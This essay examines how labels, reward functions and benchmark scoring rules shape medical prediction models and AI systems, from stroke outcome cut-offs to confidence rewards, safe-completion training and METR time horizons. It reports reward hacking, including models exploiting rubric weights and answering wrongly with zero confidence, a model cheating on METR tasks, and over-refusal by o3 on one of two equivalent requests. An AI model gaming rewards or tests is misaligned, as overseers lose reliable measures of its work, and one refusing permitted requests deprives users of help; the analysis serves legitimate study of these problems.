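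Another method is to choose the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is the share of cases a model detects plus the share of non-cases it clears, minus 1. This choice also implies a ratio of harms, although the formula doesn't include one explicitly. If the predicted probabilities are accurate, the best threshold equals the share of patients who have the disease. In a group where 10% have cancer, a missed cancer then counts as much as 9 needless biopsies, and in a group where 30% have it, only as much as 2.3. As with the weights implied by a rank test, the ratio changes with the mix of patients, even though the harms of a missed cancer and a needless biopsy stay the same.

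A well-chosen threshold can't make up for a label that omits a difference that matters to patients. Suppose two stroke patients each have a 30% chance of reaching levels 0 to 2 after an operation. If they don't, one will be at level 3 and the other will die. A model trained to predict only whether patients reach levels 0 to 2 gives both the same number, so they get the same decision at every threshold. Letting patients choose their own thresholds wouldn't help, because the prediction doesn't distinguish level 3 from death.

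The rule also assumes that treatment brings the same benefit $B$ to everyone with the condition. When outcomes have several levels, it is better to compare the expected state scores with and without treatment, and to treat if

$$\sum_k s_k \left(p_k^{\text{treated}} - p_k^{\text{untreated}}\right) > 0.$$

This requires predictions for both options. Luo and colleagues' model provides neither, because it predicts only one class of outcomes, and only for patients whose operation succeeded.

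### Labels that record doctors' decisions

Some labels record what doctors did rather than how patients fared. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* describes a model that predicts which heart patients will be referred for an invasive examination of their arteries. Its proposed use is to decide who should skip a scan and go straight to the examination. But the model can only estimate whom doctors would refer. If doctors refer too few women, an accurate model will too, and when it leaves out a woman whom doctors wrongly overlooked, that will count as a correct prediction in testing.

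People easily confuse predicting what will happen with deciding what should happen. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) asked 37 graduate students with some training in machine learning to define prediction tasks in areas such as lending and organ transplants. In the transplant group, some students described the task as deciding who should receive an organ, and others as predicting who would receive one.

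Transfer to intensive care, which might serve as a label for "the patient got much worse", has similar problems. It depends on whether the unit has a free bed, so two equally ill patients can get different labels on different nights. A patient who has chosen comfort care may die on the ward without being transferred, and would count as not getting worse. If the model's alarm leads doctors to treat a patient early and the patient recovers on the ward, the records also show no transfer. A model retrained on those records will give similar patients a lower risk, even though the first patient's recovery depended on the alarm.

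Doctors' decisions also determine which patients have a label. One data scientist interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues was building a model to find people at risk of coeliac disease among all the patients of a general clinic. The first version predicted test results well, but only patients who already looked ill to their doctors had taken the test, so the results revealed little about everyone else. The team could not solve this problem and abandoned the project.

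### Predictions that bring themselves about

The most serious problem arises when doctors stop treatment because they expect a poor outcome. Patients who remain in a coma after a cardiac arrest often depend on life support, and doctors may withdraw it if they expect a very poor recovery. The patient then dies, and the death counts as a poor outcome in the records, even if the patient would have recovered with more time.

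Suppose 100 comatose patients have a certain abnormality on a brain scan, and 30 of them would recover well if treatment continued. Doctors believe patients with this abnormality have almost no chance of recovering, so they withdraw treatment from 80 of them, unable to tell which ones would recover. All 80 die, including 24 who would have recovered. Of the other 20 patients, 6 recover and 14 don't. The records therefore contain 94 poor outcomes, although there would have been 70 if treatment had continued for everyone.

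A model trained on these records will predict a 94% risk of a poor outcome for the next patient with the same abnormality. If doctors respond by withdrawing treatment from every such patient, the next 100 will all die. Predicting a poor outcome was correct for 94% of the first group and is correct for 100% of the second, so the model seems more accurate even though avoidable deaths have risen from 24 to 30.

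Leaving out the patients whose treatment doctors withdrew would give the right answer in this example, since 14 of the remaining 20, or 70%, had a poor outcome. But this is only because the doctors' choices were unrelated to the patients' real chances. In practice, doctors are more likely to continue treatment for patients who show other hopeful signs, so the abnormality would look less dangerous among the remaining patients than it is.

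The same thing can happen when doctors withhold an operation. In a hospital that never offers skull-opening surgery to patients over 60, a model trained on past records would predict about a 70% risk of death, the rate with intensive care alone in DESTINY II. The prediction would be accurate while the policy lasted, and it might persuade surgeons that operating was pointless. DESTINY II assigned patients to surgery at random rather than by doctors' expectations, so it was able to show that surgery roughly halved the risk.

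Ordinary follow-up corrects doctors only when they are too hopeful, because they continue treatment and eventually see that the patient has not recovered. If they stop treatment because they are too pessimistic, the patient's death seems to confirm their judgment.

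## Rewards and training labels for AI systems

A clinical model's label affects patients only when someone acts on the prediction. But when developers train a system that answers questions or drives a car by itself, their definition of a good outcome directly shapes what the system does. In reinforcement learning, the system tries something, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earn a high one. Developers of language models often have the model write several answers to the same question and score each one. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If every answer gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that question.

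A simple rule can sometimes supply the reward, for example by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known solution. For open-ended requests, developers often rely on preference labels, which record people's choice of the better of two answers. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which developers pool these choices, fit a reward model that predicts them, and train the language model to score well on it. Either way, training uses only the final number, so developers have to decide, much as trial investigators do, which outcomes to put in the same class, how to rank the rest, and how to combine several qualities into one score.

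### Scoring "I don't know"

The simplest reward for a factual question is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that this scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, and a lucky guess the same as a well-founded answer. A model with a 5% chance of being right therefore gets a higher average reward by guessing than by saying "I don't know". In the *TruthRL* (2025) experiments, training with this reward quickly reduced abstention to almost zero.

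Other rewards put "I don't know" elsewhere. Let $s_R$, $s_A$ and $s_W$ be the scores for a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer, and let $p$ be the probability that the model's answer is right. Answering earns $p\,s_R + (1-p)\,s_W$ on average, which is more than abstaining earns if

$$p > \frac{s_A - s_W}{s_R - s_W}.$$

| Reward | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays if $p$ is above |
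|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining counts as wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Errors cost a point | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| Abstaining counts as right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

With the last of these rewards, a model could earn the maximum score by never answering. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used it anyway to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model learned to abstain on 55.2% of one set of factual questions and 27.5% of a set of science questions, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. According to the paper, the model kept confident answers and dropped doubtful ones because this was the smallest change in behaviour that raised the reward. The good result therefore depended on how training worked as well as on the scores the reward assigned.

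A reasonable set of scores can also fail during training. TruthRL's reward, which subtracts a point for errors, preserved a useful amount of abstention, but *KARL* (2026) describes how the same scores can lead a model to abstain on everything. Early in training, many groups of answers contain only errors and abstentions, and in those groups abstaining always scores above average. The model abstains more and more often until all its answers to a question are the same, and then it stops learning.

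Damani and colleagues instead ask the model to state how confident it is in its answer. If $c$ is the stated confidence, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (c - y)^2.$$

An answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. With 10% confidence, it earns 0.19 if it is right and −0.01 if it is wrong. One might worry that a model would give answers it knows to be wrong, with zero confidence, to avoid the penalty. However, the average reward works out as

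$$p^2 - (c - p)^2,$$

which is highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. The reward is then $p^2$, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

To test this, Damani and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. The table gives accuracy and calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

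| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on those tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question used in training. On unfamiliar questions, the right-or-wrong reward made the model's confidence less reliable than before training. The new reward improved calibration there too, but a calibration error of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers.

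When a model states its confidence, users can decide for themselves whether it is high enough, much as Jeffrey wanted scientists to report probabilities and leave decisions to others. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to answer only if it can meet a required accuracy $t$, which the user puts in the request. The reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. If the user wants 90% accuracy, one wrong answer therefore cancels out nine right ones.

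In an earlier attempt to train with this reward, the model behaved the same whatever accuracy the user asked for. The researchers traced the failure to a step in a common training method, which subtracts the group's average from each score and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group contains four errors and four abstentions. If an error scores 9 points below an abstention, the scores lie 4.5 above and below the average, and dividing by the standard deviation of 4.5 gives 1 for each abstention and −1 for each error. If an error scores only 1 point below an abstention, the results are the same. The division therefore removes the developers' judgment of how bad an error is, unless the group contains correct answers, errors and abstentions, which was rare.

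He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the rewards for high targets to keep training stable. When they raised the target from 10% to 90%, their smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model clearly responded to the user's target but still fell short of 90%. On a test of factual knowledge where it could correctly answer under 5% of the questions, it fell short of the target by 38 percentage points on average.

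### Refusing or complying

Developers have also trained chatbots to answer harmless requests fully and refuse harmful ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how this fails when the user's intention is unclear. The OpenAI researchers asked the company's o3 model for the technical details of igniting a material used in fireworks. The model fully answered a neutrally worded request but refused a slightly more suspicious one for the same information.

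Their alternative, which they used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the request. One grader gives the answer a safety score $s$, which is 1 if it complies fully with the safety policy, 0 if it clearly or severely violates it, and in between for minor or borderline violations. Another gives a helpfulness score $h$ from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. The reward is the product:

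$$r = h \times s.$$

With some invented scores, four answers to a risky request might compare like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful overview with one risky detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Safe general overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal without explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

A safe overview now scores higher than a bare refusal, which would not be possible with a reward for refusing correctly. But the answer with a risky detail scores higher still. The stated aim is to be as helpful as possible while strictly following the policy, but multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores lets extra helpfulness make up for a minor violation. How often this happens depends on how severely the safety grader marks such violations.

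Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related requests to ChatGPT. They first compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The new method made answers to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. On malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, because the model offered cautions and alternatives instead of only refusing. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

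The researchers also compared GPT-5 with o3, although these models differ in many other ways. On 620 requests related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could cause moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A count of unsafe answers alone would not show this difference.

Even so, some of the measures have familiar problems. The automated helpfulness scores cover only safe answers, so the average can change only because different answers pass the safety check, just as a success rate among stroke survivors can change when more patients die. The human reviewers rated safety on four levels, but the 90% figure combines "borderline safe" with "safe". Yuan and colleagues also publish the full distribution, which supports their conclusion because the share of answers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third.

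Other researchers want to keep a strict division between requests a model should answer and requests it should refuse. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps that division and changes only the refusals, adding explanations and constructive alternatives.

### One label from several annotators

Developers often ask several people whether a text is harmful and keep only the majority's choice, so a two-to-one vote produces the same label as a unanimous one. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined a public collection of 20,148 posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three annotators. The annotators disagreed on almost half of the posts used for training. In 43% of the disputed posts in the test set, all three saw harm but disagreed about whether the post was hateful or only offensive.

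Annotators who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive may have read it in the same way but drawn the line in different places. They had also marked the words that justified their choice, and 58% of the pairs who disagreed had marked largely the same words. With only three annotators per post, though, the researchers could not rule out that some disagreements were mistakes.

A language model trained on the majority labels was right about 80% of the unanimous posts and 58% of the disputed ones. When it misclassified a post on the line between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was still 71%. Training on the share of votes for each label did not significantly improve accuracy. Giving the model a separate output for each annotator lowered its confidence in these errors to 50%, but also lowered its accuracy on disputed posts to 55%. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude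 that the labels rather than the models are at fault. This is plausible, but it also makes the accuracy figures hard to interpret, because a prediction on a disputed post counts as correct if it matches a label that at least one annotator rejected.

One recommendation is to rate harm on a scale, for example from 1 to 5. This would preserve more information than a yes-or-no label, but people may use the scale differently. In *DisaBench* (2026), four annotators rated how harmful various prompts were to disabled people. They ranked the types of harm almost identically, yet their individual median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. If developers then counted every prompt rated 3 or above as harmful, at least half of the prompts would be harmful by one annotator's ratings and at least half would not be by another's.

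The choice of annotators can also change the labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) used ratings from 0 to 100, with a cut-off at 50, and took the majority view of five annotators at a time. Using only the more consistent annotators changed the label of 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent ones changed 11. The most consistent annotators also gave higher harm ratings, so removing unreliable annotators for quality control would also have made the labels stricter in this case.

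Instead of taking a majority vote, developers can report how the votes were divided, much as one can publish the share of stroke patients at every level of disability. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a model that reported this division for the severity of cyberbullying matched both men's and women's judgments better than a model trained on majority labels, although the gap between the two groups stayed the same. However, reinforcement learning needs a single number for each answer, which may hide the disagreement again. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even if training had used every annotator's label.

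### What a driving reward accepts

A reward function for a self-driving car has to place a crash somewhere relative to arriving and not setting out at all. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, devised a way to recover this trade-off from the reward. They compare three trips: the car arrives, stays parked, or crashes halfway. Almost everyone would rank them in that order. If the total rewards $G$ follow the same order, there is a probability $p$ of arriving at which setting out is exactly as good as staying parked:

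$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrives}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crashes}}.$$

One of their examples is a reward that Isele and colleagues used in 2018 to train a car to cross an intersection. The car loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that crossing takes 4 seconds and that a parked car waits until the 20-second time limit:

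| Trip | Time penalty | Result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Stays parked | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Crashes halfway | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{-1 - (-10.1)}{0.8 - (-10.1)} = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.835.$$

With a collision penalty of 10, a car that crashed on 16% of its attempts would still earn more reward than one that never moved. The crossing is only about 20 metres long, so the break-even point is one collision every 0.11 km. To accept no more than one crash in 10,000 attempts, the designers would have to raise the penalty to about 18,000.

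Most of the other rewards were worse. Of the nine that Knox and colleagues could analyse this way, seven gave a higher total for crashing halfway than for staying parked, although one of the seven was for a racing game. The strictest of the nine still allowed about one collision per kilometre, roughly 2,000 times the rate the researchers estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

These figures describe the rewards, not how the trained cars drove. Designers also have a practical reason to set low penalties, because a car that crashes often at first might learn never to move if the penalty is heavy. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to the proper level as the car improves, which would help training without building a tolerance for crashes into the final goal. But the designers may never have chosen a proper level, since all eight teams that explained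 their methods had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

Rewards for progress raise a problem that also affects average disability scores. Suppose a taxi earns points in proportion to the distance it covers towards its destination. A taxi that always drops its passengers off halfway then scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting out. Most passengers would prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose expressing all outcomes in money, partly because governments already put a value on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per life in 2020. Expressing outcomes in money would make the weights explicit, though people could still dispute them.

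He and colleagues later developed a method for language models in which the user sets the break-even point and that determines the penalty, rather than the reverse.

### Adding up rubric items

For open-ended questions, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain. A language model checks whether the answer meets each item. The reward is usually a weighted sum,

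$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,g_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of item $i$, and $g_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Rubrics can also include negative weights for mistakes. Like a composite endpoint, the sum turns several kinds of result into one number, but here the weights are visible.

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model, rather than a person, writes the items and their weights for each question. Its instructions describe essential, important and optional items, as well as pitfalls, and include the rule that leaving out an essential item "invalidates the response". A weighted sum does not enforce this rule. Suppose someone asks about sudden chest pain, and the rubric gives 5 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 3 points for each of three important items and 1 point for each of two optional ones. An answer that includes everything except the ambulance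 gets 11 of 16 points, or 0.69. An answer with only the ambulance and one important item gets 8 points, or 0.50.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) treats this as reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. One remedy is to give credit for a group of items only if the answer meets all of them. *V-Rubrics* (2026) uses a veto, in which a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for everything else. The veto protects against serious mistakes, but it gives a good answer with one pitfall no more credit than a useless answer, so how well it works depends on which pitfalls are listed.

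Other methods change the weights during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) starts with four classes of severity, then gives more weight to the kinds of items the model keeps failing and less to those it has mastered. This focuses training on where the model can still improve, and the method includes limits meant to preserve the original priorities. But each weight then reflects both an item's importance and its difficulty for the model, much as the weights in a rank test depend on how many patients are at each level.

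Changing the reward weights does not always change behaviour. *RUBAS* (2026) trained three models to act safely, using either weights that a language model wrote for each task or one fixed set for all tasks. Safety scores differed by at most 3 percentage points, and usefulness scores by at most 1. Two sensible sets of weights may favour the same behaviour.

In other cases, a small change of weight has a large effect. Damani and colleagues' confidence reward combines a score for being right with an equally weighted penalty for misstated confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, doubled the weight of the penalty. A model that has probability $p$ of being right, and states that confidence accurately, then earns $p - 2p(1-p)$ on average, which is negative whenever $p$ is between 0 and one half.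 For those questions, the model does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on a version of the two-paragraph questions. The table shows the share it answered correctly:

| Questions | Right-or-wrong reward | Confidence penalty, weight 1 | Confidence penalty, weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63% | 63% | 53% |
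| Medium | 43% | 42% | 23% |
| Hard | 21% | 20% | 10% |

As the formula predicts, the doubled penalty did the most damage, relative to the starting level, on the hardest questions. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. The same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of maths problems but had hardly any effect on another, so testing only on the second set would not have revealed the flaw.

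### When training exploits the definition

A trial endpoint measures the result of a treatment without changing the treatment, whereas a reward is used to change the AI system it scores. In TREVO 2, a cut at levels 0 to 2 would have hidden the extra deaths with the newer device but would not have caused them. Suppose engineers had instead redesigned the device thousands of times and kept every change that put more patients at levels 0 to 2. They would have kept even changes that killed more of the other patients, because those deaths could not lower the score.

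In reinforcement learning, if a definition puts two outcomes in the same class, nothing in training discourages the worse one, and training will favour it if it helps to raise the reward elsewhere. Knox and colleagues describe a common case in which a system that earns points for progress moves in circles, collecting points repeatedly without reaching its goal. They also note that leaving something out of a reward amounts to being indifferent to it. If a car earns points for progress but not for comfort, training does not discourage harsh braking.

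The difference is partly one of degree. Drug companies also choose treatments and endpoints likely to produce good results, but this happens more slowly, and regulators can still weigh the other outcomes. AI developers can likewise examine how a system behaves, correct the reward and train again. But Knox and colleagues warn that a reward adjusted this way may suit only the situations in which the designers tested it.

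### Written principles instead of labels

A possible reply is that developers can depend less on any single label by training models to follow broad written principles. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) is a step in this direction. It organises its guidance on model behaviour around five values: faithfulness to what people intend, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgment in situations that specific instructions do not cover.

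Principles can help fill the gaps left by a short list of labels. For example, a principle of care might guide a model towards other help it could offer, which a rule about refusing harmful requests does not cover. Safe-completion training already works partly this way. Before the reinforcement stage, OpenAI gives a model the written safety policy to use while answering example requests, then trains on its reasoning and answers so that later models learn to apply the policy without being shown it.

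People who share a principle may still disagree about how to apply it. The mental health experts in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) would presumably all have endorsed minimising harm, but the paper found that they disagreed about the safety of AI answers because they held different clinical philosophies, and that averaging the scores could not resolve their disagreement.

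If developers use reinforcement learning to teach the principles, someone has to turn them into a reward. In the earlier example, the overview with a risky detail had a helpfulness score of 0.9, and the fully safe one earned a reward of 0.60. Two graders could read the same principle about harm and score the risky answer's safety at 0.8 and 0.5. Its reward would then be 0.72 with the first grader and 0.45 with the second, so the first grader's scores would train the model to include the detail and the second's would train it to leave the detail out.

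## Pass marks and scores in AI benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Developers compete for high scores and customers use them to compare models, so the scoring rule can influence how models behave, though less directly than a reward does in training.

### Guessing and admitting ignorance

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models make up facts partly because most benchmarks reward guessing. On these benchmarks, as with a right-or-wrong reward in training, a model that guesses when unsure outscores an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty.

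The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates answers from 1 to 10, but under the grading instructions an honest "I don't know" may score below a passable answer that contains invented facts.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence target $t$ and that a wrong answer lose $t/(1-t)$ points, the same penalty that He and colleagues later used in training. Answering then raises the model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above $t$. For a target of 75%, Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3. Some exams for people, such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have also deducted points for wrong answers.

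Researchers had penalised wrong answers before, but mostly without telling the model the size of the penalty. The choice of penalty can then decide the ranking, because a high one favours models that answer only when confident and a low one favours models that guess more. If the question states a confidence target, a single model can adjust how readily it answers and do best at every target. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the use and the user. Their method treats all models alike, but readers still have to decide which target suits them. Someone checking drug doses should look at results for a very high target, while someone collecting ideas for a quiz might accept a target near zero.

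SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, shows how much the penalty can matter. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* explains that graders sort answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, which lets readers apply their own scores. The company's post accompanying the paper, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives these shares for two of its models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
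|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, o4-mini leads the newer model by 24 points to 22. With a penalty of one point per error, it scores −51 and the newer model scores −4. o4-mini comes out ahead only if the penalty is below about 0.04 points, which means treating a wrong answer as less than a twentieth as bad as a right answer is good. However, both models might have answered fewer questions if the instructions had mentioned a penalty.

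These figures also complicate the argument that benchmarks cause models to guess. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong grading, but they do not measure how much benchmark scores influence developers. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate than the older o4-mini, so the pressure to maximise accuracy is evidently not decisive.

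### A current test that penalises errors

AA-Omniscience, a test of 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics, does penalise errors. Its net score adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for invented ones and leaves abstentions neutral, according to the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The company also includes the test in its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted overall score, but applies a different rule there. Accuracy contributes up to 10 of the index's 100 points, and avoiding hallucination up to 5. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right.

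Applying these rules to the SimpleQA shares shows how they differ. The last row adds an imaginary model that never answers:

| Model | No penalty | One-point penalty | Index rule (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | −4 | 5.5 |
| o4-mini | 24 | −51 | 2.5 |
| Never answers | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

Each rule puts a different model first. The one-point penalty favours declining to answer, because answering is worthwhile only if a model is right more than 50% of the time, and gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on only 46% of the questions it answered. Under the index rule, a model that could not answer any question correctly would still get a third of the available points by declining them all, because it would never be wrong. This is hard to defend as a measure of knowledge, although such a model would do badly on the rest of the index.

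All three rules treat every error as equally serious, so a model loses as much for getting a minor date wrong as for getting a lethal dose wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, calling the division into right, wrong and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy".

### All-or-nothing scores and "emergent abilities"

Many tasks have several parts, and benchmark designers have to decide whether an answer that gets most of them right deserves any credit. This choice was central to a dispute about whether AI abilities appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. Such abilities worried safety researchers because tests of small models would give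 no warning of them.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the apparent jumps involved one of two measures: whether the answer matched the correct text exactly, or whether the model preferred the correct option in a multiple-choice question. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic answers that were close to correct, the same family of models improved gradually.

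The effect is easy to calculate. If a model gets each part of a task right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it gets all $n$ parts right with probability $p^n$. The table shows the results for a sum with a five-digit answer and for a task with 13 requirements:

| Each part right | All 5 digits right | All 13 requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.01% |
| 70% | 17% | 1% |
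| 90% | 59% | 25% |
| 95% | 77% | 51% |
| 99% | 95% | 88% |

A steady improvement in the first column looks like a sudden, late one in the last. Current benchmarks still use such rules. GDP.pdf, which is part of the Intelligence Index, tests how well models answer professional questions about long documents. It has 100 tasks with 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task, and its main score counts only the attempts that meet every criterion. Artificial Analysis also reports the average share of criteria met, which shows whether a model with a low main score is close to passing.

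Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact matching could hide gradual gains. In a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei added that for some tasks only an exact answer is useful, because someone who asks for a sum has no use for a number that only shares most of its digits. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, later found that scoring did not explain every jump. They compared models by their error in predicting text during training instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until that error fell below a certain level, even with measures that gave credit for gradual improvement.

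Partial credit is therefore better for forecasting, while exact scoring is often better for judging whether a model is already useful. The distinction matters most for dangerous abilities. A model that completes 70% of the steps in a 13-step cyberattack might complete the whole attack only 1% of the time, and a safety team that records only complete attacks would see little cause for concern. An improvement to 90% per step would raise the success rate to 25%.

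### How reliable is reliable enough

The AI evaluation group METR uses a pass mark of a different kind in its "time horizon", one of the most quoted measures of AI progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the length of task, measured by how long it usually takes people, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Experts, mostly in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, attempt each task and METR records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks six times each, and METR fits a curve to their success rates. In simplified form, the curve is

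$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (T/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $T$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the AI works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. In August 2025, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These two figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.8, which makes it possible to estimate the horizon for other success rates:

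| Required success rate | GPT-5's horizon | A failure is as bad as |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1 success is good |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 4 successes are good |
| 90% | about 9 minutes | 9 successes are good |
| 99% | about 30 seconds | 99 successes are good |

The last column uses the same formula as the penalty for wrong answers. The 50% horizon suits tasks where a failure does no more harm than a success does good, for example when a programmer can quickly check the result and discard it. The 80% horizon is more useful when checking is slow or mistakes do serious harm. Even 80% is low for work with several stages, because an agent with an 80% chance of success at each of five stages completes all five only about a third of the time.

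The 90% and 99% rows are extrapolations and may be far off. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming METR's curve. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Because difficulty changes so little between 2 and 30 minutes, horizons in that range, including GPT-5's 25 minutes, are also sensitive to small changes in the success rate.

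METR's data suggest that running an agent again would only sometimes make up for a 50% success rate. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts could therefore raise the share of tasks it solves to about two thirds, provided someone can recognise the correct result.

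### What else moves the time horizon

The horizon depends on the tasks METR includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and doubled the number that take people at least 8 hours. Although the models had not changed, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. As a result, the estimated doubling time of horizons for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the change partly to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks, and considers the new set an improvement.

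The horizon also depends on how METR times people. The usual method averages only successful human attempts, like a stroke study that reports results only for survivors. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A larger systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the horizon is a better guide to the pace of progress than to what a particular model can do.

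Cheating had an even larger effect. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes METR's attempt in June 2026 to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that sometimes cheated on the tasks:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Counts as failure | about 11.3 hours |
| Left out | about 71 hours |
| Counts as success | more than 270 hours |

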